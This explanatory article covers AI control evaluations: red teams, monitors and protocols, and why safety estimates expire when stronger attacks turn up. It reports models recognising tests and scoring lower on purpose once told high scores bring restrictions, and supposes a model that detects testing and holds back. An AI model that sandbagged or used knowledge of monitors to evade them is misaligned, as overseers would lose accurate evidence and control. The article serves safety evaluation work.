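# How safety estimates from AI control evaluations expire when red teams find new attacks

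## What does a control evaluation estimate?

A control evaluation tests whether the safeguards around an AI model would prevent harm if the model were trying to cause it. For the test, the testers assume the model has this aim, whether or not they believe it does. They have the model attack and count how often the safeguards fail to prevent the harm. The *International AI Safety Report* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026) still describes AI control, the field that develops these evaluations, as nascent.

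A control evaluation produces a safety estimate that a developer can use when deciding whether to deploy a model. The estimate depends on the strongest attack the red team has found so far, so it can fall when the team finds a stronger one, even if the system hasn't changed.

### Why assume the worst of the model?

*An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security* (Shah, Irpan et al., 2025) sets out Google DeepMind's plans for preventing severe harm from AI. It distinguishes misuse, where a user deliberately tries to do damage with the model, from misalignment, where the model knowingly causes harm that its developer did not intend. Developers try to train misalignment away, but they cannot fully predict or control what a model learns in training, and ordinary tests may miss a failure. According to Bengio and colleagues, models now regularly recognise test prompts as tests. In some experiments,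 models also scored lower than usual on ability tests after researchers told them that high scores would bring restrictions. Good behaviour under observation is therefore weak evidence of good behaviour elsewhere.

Shah and colleagues therefore want a second line of defence that holds even if training has failed. They borrow it from computer security and treat the model as an untrusted insider, someone who has access but has not yet earned trust. A bank does something similar when it requires a second signature on large transfers without suspecting any particular clerk. To test whether that rule works, the bank would have to get someone to try to steal.

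The problem is most pressing inside AI companies, which use their newest models before release. Delaney, Maheshwari and colleagues (2026) point out in *Risk Reporting for Developers' Internal AI Model Use* that these models often have access to training infrastructure, the company's code and the pipelines that test for safety. Anthropic used one such model, Mythos Preview, internally for at least six weeks before announcing it in April 2026.

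Delaney and colleagues sort the evidence about a misbehaving model into means, motive and opportunity, which helps show how control evaluations differ from other tests. Capability tests cover means, such as whether the model could write the malicious code. Other tests look for motive, for instance by giving the model an apparent chance to misbehave and watching whether it does. Control evaluations cover opportunity. They assume the model is able and willing to misbehave, and measure how much the safeguards still allow it to do.

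While a model is too weak to cause serious harm, its developer can rely on capability tests alone to argue that it is safe. Shah and colleagues call this an inability argument, and warned in 2025 that it might soon stop applying. Once it does, the case for safety has to rely on the safeguards.

In tests of whether a model refuses harmful requests, the adversary is the user rather than the model. Testers write requests that the model should refuse and check whether it complies. *Evaluating Human-AI Safety* (2026) criticises current practice because these tests end as soon as harmful content appears. A control evaluation continues after that point, because the testers still have to find out whether the safeguards catch the harmful output before it does damage. A perfect record of refusals doesn't settle that, since a control evaluation tests the case where the user asks for something innocent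 and the model does something harmful on its own initiative.

### The parts of the test

The red team is the people or systems that search for attacks on the safeguards under test. According to Shah and colleagues, the red team can prompt or further train the model to try to cause harm, or human red-teamers can take over the model's role in the exercise. The attack always aims at a stand-in for real harm, such as a hidden flaw in a program that a user asked the model to write.

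The red team tries to get past the protocol, a fixed set of rules for checking, allowing or blocking the model's actions. One part of the protocol, the monitor, judges whether an action is suspicious. The monitor may be a person, a simple program or another AI model.

An attack strategy is a general plan for causing harm despite the safeguards. The red team can try the same strategy in many runs, where a run is one pass by the model through a task under the protocol. The strategy's attack success rate is the share of runs in which it causes the harm.

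Developers may then use the results of a control evaluation in a safety case. *Safety cases for frontier AI* (Buhl, Sett et al., 2024) describes a safety case as a document that argues step by step, with evidence for each claim, that a system poses no unacceptable risk when used in a stated way. The nuclear power and aviation industries have long used such documents. A safety case must state its objectives (what counts as safe enough) and its scope (the conditions under which the argument holds). The control evaluation provides part of the evidence that the system meets those objectives within that scope.

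### From runs to a safety estimate

Suppose that the red team tries *k* attack strategies. Write *r*₁ for the attack success rate of the first strategy, *r*₂ for that of the second, and so on. The safety estimate is one minus the highest of them:

safety estimate = 1 − max(*r*₁, *r*₂, …, *r*ₖ)

In an invented example, an evaluation tests three strategies with 200 runs each. The first causes harm in 4 runs, the second in 10 and the third in 18, so their success rates are 2%, 5% and 9%. The safety estimate is 1 minus the highest rate, which is 1 − 0.09, or 0.91.

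The formula uses the maximum because an adversary can choose its strategy. A model trying to do harm, if it could tell good plans from bad ones, would have no reason to use all three equally. It would also be easy to make an average misleadingly low. In the example, the red team could reduce the mean success rate from about 5.3% to 1.2% by adding ten strategies that never work, while the maximum would stay at 9%.

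The 0.91 is conditional on the model attacking with the best plan on the list. A control evaluation provides no evidence about how likely the model is to do this, so the 0.91 does not mean that the deployment has a 9% chance of ending in disaster.

The figure also applies to a single run, and a model deployed in a company may go through thousands. If each attempt succeeds with probability *p*, independently of the others, the chance of at least one success in *K* attempts is 1 − (1 − *p*)ᴷ. At 9% per attempt, 20 attempts give a chance of about 85%. Staff who caught the first attempt would presumably intervene before the model made 19 more, so the true figure depends heavily on what happens after an alarm. A safety estimate leaves out this response unless the evaluators include it in the test.

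A safety estimate therefore differs from the kind of claim that a safety case must support. In an illustrative sketch, Buhl and colleagues define unacceptable risk as a one-in-ten-million or greater chance per year of an event that kills at least 1,000 people. Converting a success rate per run into an annual probability of such an event requires assumptions about how often a model would attack and how much damage one successful attack would do. Shah and colleagues acknowledge a similar gap for red-teaming against misuse, which can show how difficult it is to reach a dangerous capability, but they say that relating this difficulty to overall risk needs more research.

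### What the number depends on

A safety estimate is specific to a particular combination of model, safeguards, tasks, scoring rule and red team. If any of these changes, the estimate may change too.

The success rate depends partly on the model used to attack. A more capable model can carry out plans that a weaker one would bungle. The red team also has to get a real effort out of the model, or the success rate will partly reflect how readily and how well it plays an attacker. Letting humans take over the attack avoids this problem, but then the result depends on what those humans can think of and carry out.

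To interpret a control evaluation, a reader needs to know which safeguards were in force during the test. Lu (2026), in *Safe AI Evaluation*, notes that evaluators may deliberately relax selected safeguards to observe behaviour that those safeguards would otherwise suppress. This is reasonable, but the resulting success rate describes the weakened system, and a reader who applies it to the deployed system will misjudge the risk.

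The red team is the hardest input for outsiders to judge. Bengio and colleagues report that red-teaming results can vary significantly with the team's make-up, its instructions, the number of rounds of attack and the tools available to the model. Time and access also matter. A team with two months, full knowledge of the protocol and a view of the monitor's verdicts runs a different test from a team with two days and no such access. Evaluators sometimes grant such advantages to make the test harsher than reality. Either way, Shah and colleagues hold that the design of a control evaluation must justify what each side is allowed to do.

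The tasks and the scoring rule can also change a success rate by as much as anything the red team does.

### A success rate needs a threat model

In *Comparison requires valid measurement*, Chouldechova, Cooper and colleagues (2026) ask when it makes sense to compare two attack success rates. Their examples come from jailbreaking, which means getting a model to comply with requests it should refuse, but they argue that the ideas apply broadly to success rates from AI red-teaming.

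Suppose that in a medical trial, 65% of patients on a new treatment are alive after three years, against 40% on the old one. These percentages are facts about the patients in the trial. The claim that the new treatment is better also concerns patients outside the trial, so the percentages serve as estimates of survival rates in a wider population. If one group's figure were for two years and the other's for three, nobody would accept the comparison, however many patients had taken part.

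For an attack success rate, the counterpart of the patient population is a threat model. Chouldechova and colleagues give it three components:

- a success criterion, which settles what counts as harm;
- a distribution of goals, meaning the harmful things an attacker might want to achieve and how much weight each one gets;
- the conditions of the attack, including the attacker's resources, information and constraints.

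Together with a rule for adding up attempts, these define the probability that an attack succeeds on a goal drawn from that distribution, under those conditions. A measured rate estimates this probability. Without the threat model, the rate still correctly describes what happened in the test, but it no longer estimates any definite quantity.

The rule for combining attempts can greatly change a measured success rate. Chouldechova and colleagues re-examine a published comparison in which one jailbreaking method scored 0.89 and a rival 0.31 on the same model. The rival got one response per goal, while the higher-scoring method got 392, of which the researchers scored the most promising. Under a rule of that kind, a goal with a 1% chance of success per response has a 98% chance of counting as a success. Chouldechova and colleagues also reran 160 test requests from an earlier study. That study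 had reported a success rate of 0.31 on one of its safest models, using one response per request and no specialised attack. With 50 responses per request, and a setting that made the responses more varied, the rate rose to 0.83. The best specialised attack in the earlier study had reached 0.88, though the scoring was not identical. Much of the apparent advantage of the higher-scoring methods may therefore have come from repeated attempts.

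The same issue arises in a control evaluation whenever the model can make several attempts within one task. The definition has to specify whether five attempts count as one run or five. Otherwise, two safety estimates for the same protocol could differ only because the runs were counted differently.

Mistakes in the choice of goals can be harder to notice. In that earlier study, one category contained ten requests that were supposed to break OpenAI's rules on political activity. Chouldechova and colleagues read them all and found one clear violation, seven borderline cases and two requests that broke no rule. A high success rate on such a set shows little about danger. A control evaluation would make a similar mistake if the "harm" in its tasks were trivial, which could make a sound protocol look bad, or if the tasks never gave the model access to anything important, which could make a poor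 protocol look good.

Then somebody has to decide, run by run, whether the attack worked. This scoring is separate from the monitor's job. The monitor has to judge while the model is acting, whereas the evaluators score afterwards and may know exactly what the red team was attempting. They still make errors, and Chouldechova and colleagues show what the errors do to the result. Let α be the true success probability, TPR the share of real successes that the scoring recognises, and FPR the share of failures that it wrongly counts as successes. The expected success rate is then

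TPR × α + FPR × (1 − α)

In one example, two systems both have a true success probability of 0.5, and the scoring is 80% accurate on each. Because the scoring makes different kinds of errors on the two systems, the measured success rates are 0.60 and 0.46, so one system looks clearly safer even though they are equally safe.

At the low success rates that a developer hopes to see, false alarms in the scoring can outnumber real successes. If an attack succeeds in 2% of runs, and the scoring catches 90% of successes but wrongly flags 5% of failures, the measured rate will be 6.7%, more than three times the true rate. Missed successes are more worrying because they raise the safety estimate. If evaluators fail to notice a subtle piece of sabotage, they count it as a win for the safeguards.

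Chouldechova and colleagues average over goals for a given method of attack, while a safety estimate also takes the maximum over strategies. The threat model must therefore also specify which strategies are open to the attacker. A developer needs to know the success rate of the best strategy on that full list, but the red team can report only the success rate of the best one it tried.

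## Why does a new attack lower the estimate when the system has not changed?

The reason lies in the gap between the attack strategies that exist and those that the red team has found.

### Why the estimate is an upper bound

Write *A* for the set of all attack strategies that the model could carry out under the threat model, and *F* for the smaller set that the red team has found and tested. Each strategy *a* has a true success rate *r*(*a*), which is the rate the red team would get from an unlimited number of runs. The developer wants to know how well the safeguards would hold up against the best strategy in *A*:

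true worst-case safety = min over *a* in *A* of (1 − *r*(*a*))

The red team can work this out only for the strategies in *F*:

safety estimate = min over *a* in *F* of (1 − *r*(*a*))

This is the earlier formula in another form, since the strategy with the highest success rate leaves the least safety.

Every strategy in *F* is also in *A*, so the minimum over *A* includes every value in the minimum over *F*, plus the values for strategies that nobody has tried. Those extra values may lower the minimum, but they can't raise it. True worst-case safety is therefore at or below the estimate, which makes the estimate an upper bound on safety.

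The same reasoning shows what happens when the red team finds a new strategy *b*:

new estimate = min(old estimate, 1 − *r*(*b*))

If a new attack *b* works better than the best known attack, the estimate drops to 1 − *r*(*b*), where *r*(*b*) is the success rate of *b*. Otherwise the estimate doesn't change, so no new attack can raise it. In practice the red team measures success rates from samples, so sampling error can move the estimate slightly up or down.

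People who test image classifiers have worked with the same kind of bound for years. They search for small changes to a picture that make the classifier mislabel it, and report the share of pictures that it still labels correctly. *Stop Walking in Circles! Bailing Out Early in Projected Gradient Descent* (2025) explains that this share is only an upper bound because checking every possible change would take too much computation. Testers have to search instead, and a better search finds more errors. In cryptography, an algorithm's security level likewise depends on the best known attack on it, according to *Security Level*, a page about the Crypto++ library of encryption software.

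A high score may mean that the defence is strong or that the attack was weak. Scionis, Melis and colleagues (2026) point out in *Adversarial Frontiers* that the standard method for testing classifiers can't distinguish between the two. They built their own sets of attacks and compared them with AutoAttack, a widely used set of four, on 13 classifiers with defences. For one way of measuring the size of a change to the input, their attacks did at least as well as AutoAttack on 8 of the 13 when allowed 4,000 passes through the model. With 12,000 passes, they did at least as well on all 13, although the classifiers had not changed.

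Scionis and colleagues also score each set of attacks by how close it comes to the best result from a large pool. But the pool contains only attacks already invented, so even a perfect score can't rule out a stronger attack.

A red team can sometimes lower the estimate just by combining attacks it already has. Suppose half the tasks in an evaluation involve databases and half involve websites. One strategy succeeds in 4% of database runs and never on websites, while another succeeds in 6% of website runs and never on databases, so their overall success rates are 2% and 3%. A model that picks the right strategy for each task would succeed in 5% of runs, so the estimate would fall from 97% to 95%.

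For the same reason, a protocol that scores 92% after a long search for attacks may well be safer than one that scores 97% after a short search. A developer who wants a high score has a reason to stop searching early. *EvalSafetyGap* (2026), a survey of how safety evaluations of language models fail, notes that developers' reports may leave out attacks that nobody ran, while academic papers tend to favour attacks that worked.

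The bound applies to the threat model that the test represents. When a test gives the attacker extra knowledge or access, *Towards the Worst-case Robustness of Large Language Models* (2025) treats the result as an upper bound on robustness against the best attacker with the same access, and as a conservative lower bound on robustness against attackers with less. The lower bound depends on the testers having searched well enough that a less informed attacker wouldn't find an attack they missed.

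### Sampling error and search error

In an invented example, a red team tests three strategies in 500 runs each and reports a safety estimate of 97%. A month later, the team finds a fourth strategy and tests it in 500 runs too.

| Strategy | Successes in 500 runs | Success rate | Safety estimate so far |
|---|---|---|---|
| First | 5 | 1% | 99% |
| Second | 10 | 2% | 98% |
| Third | 15 | 3% | 97% |
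| Fourth | 60 | 12% | 88% |

The estimate has dropped by nine percentage points, although the developer has changed nothing. A reader who checked the first result's 95% confidence interval, which gives a range of plausible values for a measured rate, would have had no reason to expect a drop to 88%. The interval for the third strategy's 3% runs from about 1.8% to 4.9%, which corresponds to a safety estimate of roughly 95% to 98%.

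The interval was correct, but it covers only the third strategy, not the fourth. It shows how far the third strategy's true success rate might be from the measured rate, given that the red team tested it only 500 times.

The gap between what the developer wants to know and what the red team reports has two parts:

total error = (best true rate in *A* − best true rate in *F*) + (best true rate in *F* − measured rate)

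The first bracket is search error and the second is sampling error. More runs reduce only the sampling error. If the team had tested the third strategy 50,000 times and again measured 3%, the interval would have narrowed to about 2.9% to 3.2%, but the search error would have been just as large. Readers would probably have trusted the 97% estimate more.

Sampling error can make a system look safer or less safe than it is, but search error can only make it look safer, because the best strategy in *A* succeeds at least as often as the best one in *F*. In the example, the search error was at least about nine percentage points when the team reported 97%. Some search error may remain, since a fifth strategy could succeed even more often.

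Chouldechova and colleagues draw a related distinction between reliability (how much a result varies from sample to sample) and validity (whether it measures the right thing). Confidence intervals address reliability, so they can't show whether the red team has tested the right attacks. Estimating what attacks it hasn't found takes other methods.

### Why the highest measured rate is slightly too high

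When a red team picks the strategy with the highest measured success rate, it tends to pick one that did well partly by luck. Statisticians call this the winner's curse. Berman, Zhang and Zhao (2026), in *Valuing Winners*, study it in experiments where a company tries several options and adopts the best. If *m*₁ and *m*₂ are the measured rates of two strategies with true rates *r*₁ and *r*₂, and E stands for the average over many repetitions of the experiment, then

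E[max(*m*₁, *m*₂)] ≥ max(*r*₁, *r*₂)

Each strategy's measured rate is right on average, but the highest one is usually one that chance has pushed up. The effect is strongest when the true rates are close together. If three strategies all have a true rate of 3% and the red team runs each 500 times, the highest measured rate will average about 3.7%. With twenty such strategies, it will average about 4.5%.

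This bias makes the system look less safe against the known attacks than it is, so it shifts the estimate in the opposite direction from search error. It also means that a small fall in the estimate may be mostly noise if the red team has tried many similar variants. But luck can hardly explain the fall from 97% to 88%, because the new strategy succeeds in 60 runs, compared with 15 for the old one.

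The remedy is to rerun the leading strategies and report the rate from the new runs only. In *Towards Reliable LLM Evaluation*, Zhang, Zhou and colleagues (2026) recommend a version of this for language-model benchmarks, where developers often try many prompts and report the best score. Their method fixes a shortlist when the search ends, then tests it on separate questions. In their experiments with eleven models, accounting for selection could change the conclusion about whether a tuned prompt was better than the default.

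Re-measuring a shortlist is safer than re-measuring the winner alone, because luck may have put the wrong strategy at the top. The red team would then get an accurate rate for an attack that isn't the strongest it has found, and would report too high a safety estimate. *A Flexible Defense Against the Winner's Curse* (Zrnic and Fithian, 2024) explains that the usual measures of uncertainty are no longer valid for a candidate chosen because it came out best. New runs therefore also repair the confidence interval, but they do not reduce search error.

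### Three causes of expiry

An estimate expires when it no longer supports the decision based on it. This can happen because the red team discovers an attack, a model becomes more capable, or an attack becomes public.

The example is a case of discovery. The fourth strategy would have worked before the red team found it, so *F* has grown while *A* has stayed the same. Finding the strategy did not change how dangerous the deployment was. If anything, the discovery makes people safer, because the developer can now do something about the attack.

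A gain in capability raises the risk itself. If a developer puts a stronger model behind the same safeguards, a plan that the old model failed to carry out may now work. Because the protocol hasn't changed, the developer could easily carry over the old estimate by mistake. Better tools can also make the same model more capable. Barnett and Thiergart (2024), in *Declare and Justify*, argue that no method can predict whether or when models will gain the ability to exploit routes to harm that evaluators have overlooked. The true worst-case safety may therefore fall some time before anyone runs a test that shows it.

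Publishing an attack matters in a control evaluation because the model may learn of it from its training data or by searching the web. If the model could not have come up with the plan by itself, publication adds a strategy to *A*. If it could have, the worst case stays the same, but an attack of this kind may become more likely because the model no longer has to invent the plan. Publication also helps other red teams, who can try the attack on their own systems. Barnett and Thiergart want developers to publish the assumptions behind their evaluations, except where this would alert malicious people to new ways of causing harm.

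Cryptographers also distinguish between discovering a weakness and gaining computing power. NIST, the US standards institute, says an organisation may have to replace its encryption because somebody breaks the algorithm or because more powerful computers become available. A break reveals a weakness that the algorithm always had, while more powerful computers make it practical to carry out an attack that used to take too long.

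When an estimate falls after a developer switches to a new model, the red team can test the cause by running the new attack with the old model. If the attack succeeds in 12% of runs with both models, the estimate fell because the team discovered a new attack. If it succeeds in 12% of runs with the new model and 1% with the old one, most of the change comes from the new model's capability. The comparison works only if the team keeps the rest of the test the same, because a change in the test can move the rate by itself, as Kaur stresses in *What AI Red-Team Evaluations Can and Cannot Prove* (2026).

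Success rates can't show whether an attack has become public. Somebody has to keep track of what people publish.

### Did the estimate expire, or was it never valid?

One might object that if the fourth attack would always have worked, the system was never 97% safe. On this view, the estimate was wrong from the start, and it is misleading to say it expired.

The evaluation behind the 97% estimate established that, as of the date of its report, this red team knew of no attack with a measured success rate above 3%, given the time and access it had. That is still true as a statement about that date. The evaluation could not establish that no attack could succeed in more than 3% of runs.

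A decision based on that finding can still go out of date. A doctor who was right to prescribe a drug in March may be wrong to continue it in May if a trial has since revealed a dangerous side effect, even though the drug has not changed.

The same problem arises under the Common Criteria, an international scheme for testing the security of IT products. Its certificates used to last indefinitely unless somebody withdrew them. *Certificate validity* (2021), a procedure from the scheme's development board (CCDB), treats a certificate as technically valid only at the time of issue, because nobody can predict how attacks will develop. Certificates now last five years by default, but that period is administrative and governs matters such as how long a product stays on the public list. Users still have to decide for themselves whether the product is safe enough.

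Even this limited validity holds only relative to what attackers and testers knew at the time, because the product may already contain an undiscovered flaw when it is certified.

The objection is stronger when the original search for attacks wasn't thorough enough. If any competent team could have found the fourth attack in an afternoon, the 97% never justified deployment, and calling it "expired" understates the error. Barnett and Thiergart think this kind of problem is common. They argue that developers cannot at present justify many of the assumptions behind AI evaluations, including that evaluators have considered every important route to harm. A model acting on its own might notice routes that people don't. If a developer can't justify such assumptions, Barnett and Thiergart would allow no conclusions beyond the specific tests.

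In control evaluations, as in tests of dangerous capabilities, a developer can't conclude that a system is safe enough to deploy just because the attacks it tried rarely succeeded. The developer also needs to argue that the search has not missed a much stronger attack. The estimate expires if the developer had good grounds for that argument and a later discovery refuted it. Without such grounds, the estimate never supported the decision to deploy.

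The measured rates remain valid in either case. In the example, the first three strategies still succeed in about 1%, 2% and 3% of runs, and the red team can keep using these figures as long as the system, the tasks and the scoring stay the same. The old bound is also still true, since safety that is at most 88% is also at most 97%, but the new bound is tighter and replaces it as the basis for decisions.

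The new estimate invalidates the decision to deploy only if it exceeds the risk the developer had agreed to accept. With a limit of 5% on the success rate, the deployment passed at 3% and fails at 12%. With a limit of 15%, it still passes, because the safety margin (the distance between the estimated risk and the highest acceptable risk) was larger than the increase in the estimate.

To work out later which claims still hold, a reader needs to know what the evaluators tested and when. *EvalSafetyGap* asks for the access date, the model version and settings, a description of any safeguards the testers can observe, and a record of whether the result held after an update. A control evaluation should also describe the red team's search, including how long the team had and what it could see.

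### Why a repaired system needs a new estimate

Suppose the developer changes the monitor so that it catches most attempts at the fourth attack, and that attack's success rate falls from 12% to 1%. The third attack is now the strongest on the list, at 3%, so it may seem that the estimate can go back to 97%.

But the red team measured that 3% on the old protocol, and the repair may have changed the rate. If human reviewers now spend more time on actions that resemble the fourth attack, they have less time for everything else. The third attack's success rate might rise to 6%, which would lower the estimate to 94%. To find out, the red team has to run a regression test, which means repeating all four attacks on the repaired system to check that they still fail.

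If the four attacks now succeed at rates of 1%, 2%, 3% and 1%, 97% is a valid upper bound for the repaired system, apart from sampling error. It is still weak support for a decision, because the red team has not yet searched for new attacks on the repaired system. A variation on the fourth attack might get past the new monitor, or the repair might have created a new vulnerability. The team also now knows that its first search missed an attack four times as successful as the best one it had found. It needs a fresh search for attacks that nobody knows yet.

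The Common Criteria rules make a similar distinction. CCDB's *Assurance Continuity* (2021) treats a certified product as changed once the developer patches it, even if the patch only fixes a bug. The developer must analyse how the change affects security and check that the new code works as part of the product. The existing certificate can cover the new version if the effect is minor, but an independent evaluator must re-examine the product if the effect is major.

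Extending a certificate in this way gives no assurance against attacks discovered since the original evaluation. For that assurance, CCDB requires a new evaluation or, if the product has not changed, a "re-assessment" against current attacks. Under an EU regulation on cybersecurity certificates, a certifier should withdraw the certificate of a product that fails re-assessment and may then issue a new one with a different scope.

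A repair can make a system safer, so the safety estimate may rise from one version to the next. If the system hasn't changed, further searching for attacks can only lower the estimate or leave it unchanged, apart from sampling error. A developer who plots the estimates over time should therefore start a new line after each repair. Otherwise, a rise caused by a less thorough search could look like an improvement in safety.

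## What does it show when a red team finds nothing new?

If a red team searches again and finds no attack stronger than the known ones, the safety estimate stays the same. The developer may want to cite this result as a reason to trust the estimate. Whether it is a good reason depends on how likely the red team was to find a stronger attack if one existed.

### The rule of three

If a red team runs one attack strategy *n* times and it never works, the strategy's true success rate, *p*, may still be above zero. If the runs are independent, the chance of *n* failures in a row is (1 − *p*)ⁿ. This falls to 5% when *p* is about 3/*n*, so statisticians take 3/*n* as the upper 95% limit on the rate. After 300 runs without a success, the limit is 1%.

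*Probability of adverse events that have not yet occurred* (Eypasch, Lefering and colleagues, 1995) recommended this rule to surgeons, some of whom were reporting series of operations with no deaths or complications. A surgeon who has not seen a particular complication in 100 operations can rule out only rates above about 3%. The rule is a good approximation when *n* is greater than 30.

The rule suits surgery because the next patient will probably resemble the last hundred, and patients don't try to make the operation fail. A model trying to cause harm would choose its attack. Suppose a red team tries ten strategies 30 times each and every attempt fails. The 300 runs give a 1% limit on the success rate, but only for a model that picks one of the ten strategies at random. Each strategy had only 30 runs, so its own limit is about 10%, and the runs set no limit for strategies the red team didn't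 try.

Kaur makes the same point about test prompts. If a system causes harm only in one kind of situation, and that situation is rare in the test but constant in deployment, the system could easily pass the test and then cause harm almost every time it is used. To draw any conclusion about deployment, the developer has to argue that the test resembles it, which is difficult when an adversary picks the situation.

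### How far should a clean result change anyone's mind?

An upper limit also leaves out whatever people knew before the test. Winkler, Smith and Fryback (2002), in *The Role of Informative Priors in Zero Numerator Problems*, warn that 95% limits chosen for caution can backfire in later decisions, and recommend using all the available information. Kaur's July 2026 analysis addresses this by separating what people believed beforehand from what the test adds.

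The analysis compares two hypotheses about a system. If the risk is elevated, the system does harm at a rate of *p*₁ per prompt. If the risk is acceptable, the rate is *p*₀, which Kaur usually sets at half of *p*₁ because safety reports most often claim a 50% improvement. After *n* independent prompts with no harm, the likelihood ratio is

Λ = P(clean result if risk is elevated) / P(clean result if risk is acceptable) = [(1 − *p*₁)/(1 − *p*₀)]ⁿ

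To update their beliefs, people multiply their prior odds of elevated risk by Λ. A ratio of 1 leaves the odds unchanged, and a ratio near 0 is strong evidence of safety.

Kaur works this out for AdvBench, a public set of 520 harmful requests. With harm rates of 0.001 and 0.0005, Λ is 0.77, so someone who thought the two hypotheses equally likely would lower the probability of elevated risk only from 50% to about 44%. With rates of 0.01 and 0.005, Λ is about 0.07, and the probability would fall from 50% to about 7%. The same clean result is therefore strong evidence against elevated risk when the harm is common, but very weak evidence when it is rare.

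The choice of *p*₀ has a limited effect on the ratio. A system that does harm once in 1,000 prompts will complete 520 prompts without harm 59% of the time. A perfectly safe system will do so every time, so the ratio would be 0.59 even if *p*₀ were zero.

Turning the formula round gives the number of clean prompts needed to reach a chosen ratio τ:

*n* ≥ ln τ / ln[(1 − *p*₁)/(1 − *p*₀)]

For small rates, this is roughly −2 ln τ / *p*₁ when *p*₀ is half of *p*₁. A harm that is ten times rarer needs about ten times as many prompts. Kaur's figures for four harm rates are:

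| Effect on the odds of elevated risk | *p*₁ = 1% | *p*₁ = 0.1% | *p*₁ = 0.01% | *p*₁ = 0.001% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cut to a half | 138 | 1,386 | 13,862 | 138,629 |
| Cut to a tenth | 458 | 4,602 | 46,049 | 460,514 |
| Cut to a hundredth | 915 | 9,204 | 92,097 | 921,028 |

How far the odds that a system is unsafe need to fall depends on how bad a mistake would be. If deploying an unsafe system is a hundred times as bad as delaying a safe one, and the odds start out even, the developer needs to cut them to a hundredth. At a harm rate of 1%, this takes 915 prompts, which is quite feasible. The largest of the eight test sets that Kaur reviewed has 2,100 prompts, too few for a harm rate of 0.1%. Even with 100,000 prompts, a clean result can't halve the odds if the harm rate is below about 0.0014%. For such harms, Kaur recommends that developers look for other kinds of evidence instead of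 building larger tests.

These figures assume independent prompts, but test writers often produce many variants of the same request, and a system that withstands one variant will probably withstand the next. Under a standard correction given by Kaur, 520 prompts in families of 25, with a correlation of 0.1 within each family, count as only about 150 independent prompts. The runs in a control evaluation can be correlated in the same way if most of them are variations on a few strategies.

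Independence can also fail because of the model. Suppose the red team relies on the model to carry out the attacks, and the model detects that it is being tested and holds back. A thousand clean runs could then all result from one decision, and a thousand more would add very little evidence.

### When the red team adapts

So far the prompts have been fixed in advance. Red teams in control evaluations usually work differently, trying something, seeing how the safeguards respond and adjusting the next attempt. Kaur extends the analysis to them by replacing the two harm rates with two rates that describe the search. Let *q*₁ be the chance that the procedure produces a harmful result if the risk is elevated, and *q*₀ the chance that it does so if the risk is acceptable. After *n* independent repetitions that find nothing,

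Λ = [(1 − *q*₁)/(1 − *q*₀)]ⁿ

Kaur measures the strength of the evidence in bits, where each bit halves the odds that the system is unsafe. With *q*₁ = 0.9 and *q*₀ = 0.1, one clean repetition gives a ratio of 0.1/0.9, or about 0.11, which is 3.17 bits. A fixed test would need roughly 4,400 prompts to provide as much evidence about a harm rate of 0.001. If both rates are 0.9, a clean repetition gives zero bits, because the red team was just as likely to find nothing in a safe system as in an unsafe one. With rates of 0.9 and 0.85, five clean repetitions give 2.92 bits, less than a single one in the first case. A red team's record of successful attacks is therefore a poor guide to how much evidence its failures provide.

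A clean result is weak evidence of safety if the red team was unlikely to succeed whether or not the system was safe. For example, a red team with two days and little access might have a 10% chance of breaking an unsafe system and a 2% chance of getting a harmful result from an acceptable one. Finding nothing would then provide about 0.12 bits of evidence, enough to lower someone's estimate of the probability that the system is unsafe from 50% to 48%.

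The starting odds matter too. Davies reports in *State of Jailbreaks* a 100% success rate in breaking the safeguards of the systems covered. Based on that record, someone might put the odds at nine to one that the next system also has a serious weakness. Suppose a red team has a 0.9 chance of finding nothing if the system has no serious weakness, and a 0.1 chance if it has one. One clean repetition would then bring the odds down to even, and a second would bring them to one to nine. Each clean result provides 3.17 bits of evidence, which is a lot for one test, but nobody would normally deploy a dangerous system at even odds of a serious weakness.

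If an expert makes a hundred attempts, each building on the last, Kaur counts the whole campaign as one trial. A second trial must start again with a different person, or with a new random start for an automated search, and use nothing from the first. Counting every attempt as a trial would greatly exaggerate the evidence.

Even a new team may not be fully independent. Suppose *q*₁ is 0.9 because nine weaknesses in ten are of a kind that every team finds, while the tenth is of a kind that no current team would think of. The developer would then learn nothing about the kind that teams miss from a second clean campaign, and multiplying the ratios would greatly overstate the evidence from the two campaigns. Teams that read the same papers and use the same tools could easily share such blind spots.

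To measure *q*₁, Kaur recommends a positive control, which is a test on a system that the evaluators know to be unsafe. For a control evaluation, the developer could plant a weakness in a copy of the protocol and see whether the red team finds it without being told. Doing this with several copies would give a rough success rate. The planted weaknesses should be about as hard to find as the ones the developer is worried about, because easier ones would make the estimate of *q*₁ too high. The other rate, *q*₀, is harder to measure because it requires a system whose risk the evaluators know to be acceptable. If they know only an upper limit on *q*₀, they can use it to calculate a lower limit on the strength of the evidence.

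Kaur's paper is a preprint from APIsec Research Labs, the research group of a security company. The mathematics is elementary, as Kaur acknowledges, and the harm rates are assumptions. The values of *q*₁ and *q*₀ are also illustrative, so the 3.17 bits don't describe any real red team. Kaur says the most important open question for the analysis is whether adaptive search can uncover rare harms with far fewer trials than the table suggests. This question matters especially for control evaluations, where the red team is usually adaptive and the flaw may be rare.

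### A clean result with a price on it

In July 2026, FAR.AI, a nonprofit that researches AI security, reported a large clean result from testing how well the safeguards of four models withstand jailbreaks. The adversary in these tests was a user rather than the model. The technical report, *AI Security Leaderboard* (2026), describes the search in enough detail to show how much evidence such a result provides.

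FAR.AI built its attacks by combining publicly known techniques. It tried 1,000 combinations chosen at random from hundreds of millions of possibilities, and 500 put together by an experienced red-teamer. The harmful requests fell into five domains: chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear, explosives, and cyber. FAR.AI called an attack a universal jailbreak if it worked on at least 75% of the 72 requests in a domain. To save money, it first tried every attack on 8 requests per domain, then tried the promising ones on 24 others, and ran only the attacks that passed both rounds on the full set.

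FAR.AI put the cost of finding a universal jailbreak at about $278 for Google's Gemini 3.1 Pro and $58 for xAI's Grok 4.5. It found no universal jailbreak for Anthropic's Claude Fable 5 or OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol, and put the cost for those two models at more than $14,200.

The $14,200 figure for each of these two models is an estimate based on the rule of three, not the amount FAR.AI spent. Since none of the 1,500 attacks worked, the upper 95% limit on the share that work is about 3 in 1,500, or one in 500. An attacker who drew attacks from this pool at random would then have to try at least 500 on average, and FAR.AI priced that search using the cost of each query. The technical report uses the same method to estimate a cost of $102 to $206 for Grok and $307 to $581 for Gemini, the two weaker models, in four of the domains. In biology, the search found no universal jailbreak for any of the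 four models.

The $14,200 is a lower limit on the average cost of finding a working attack, so a lucky attacker could pay much less. If one attack in 500 worked, an attacker trying them at random would have an 18% chance of finding one in the first 100 tries, for at most a fifth of the average cost.

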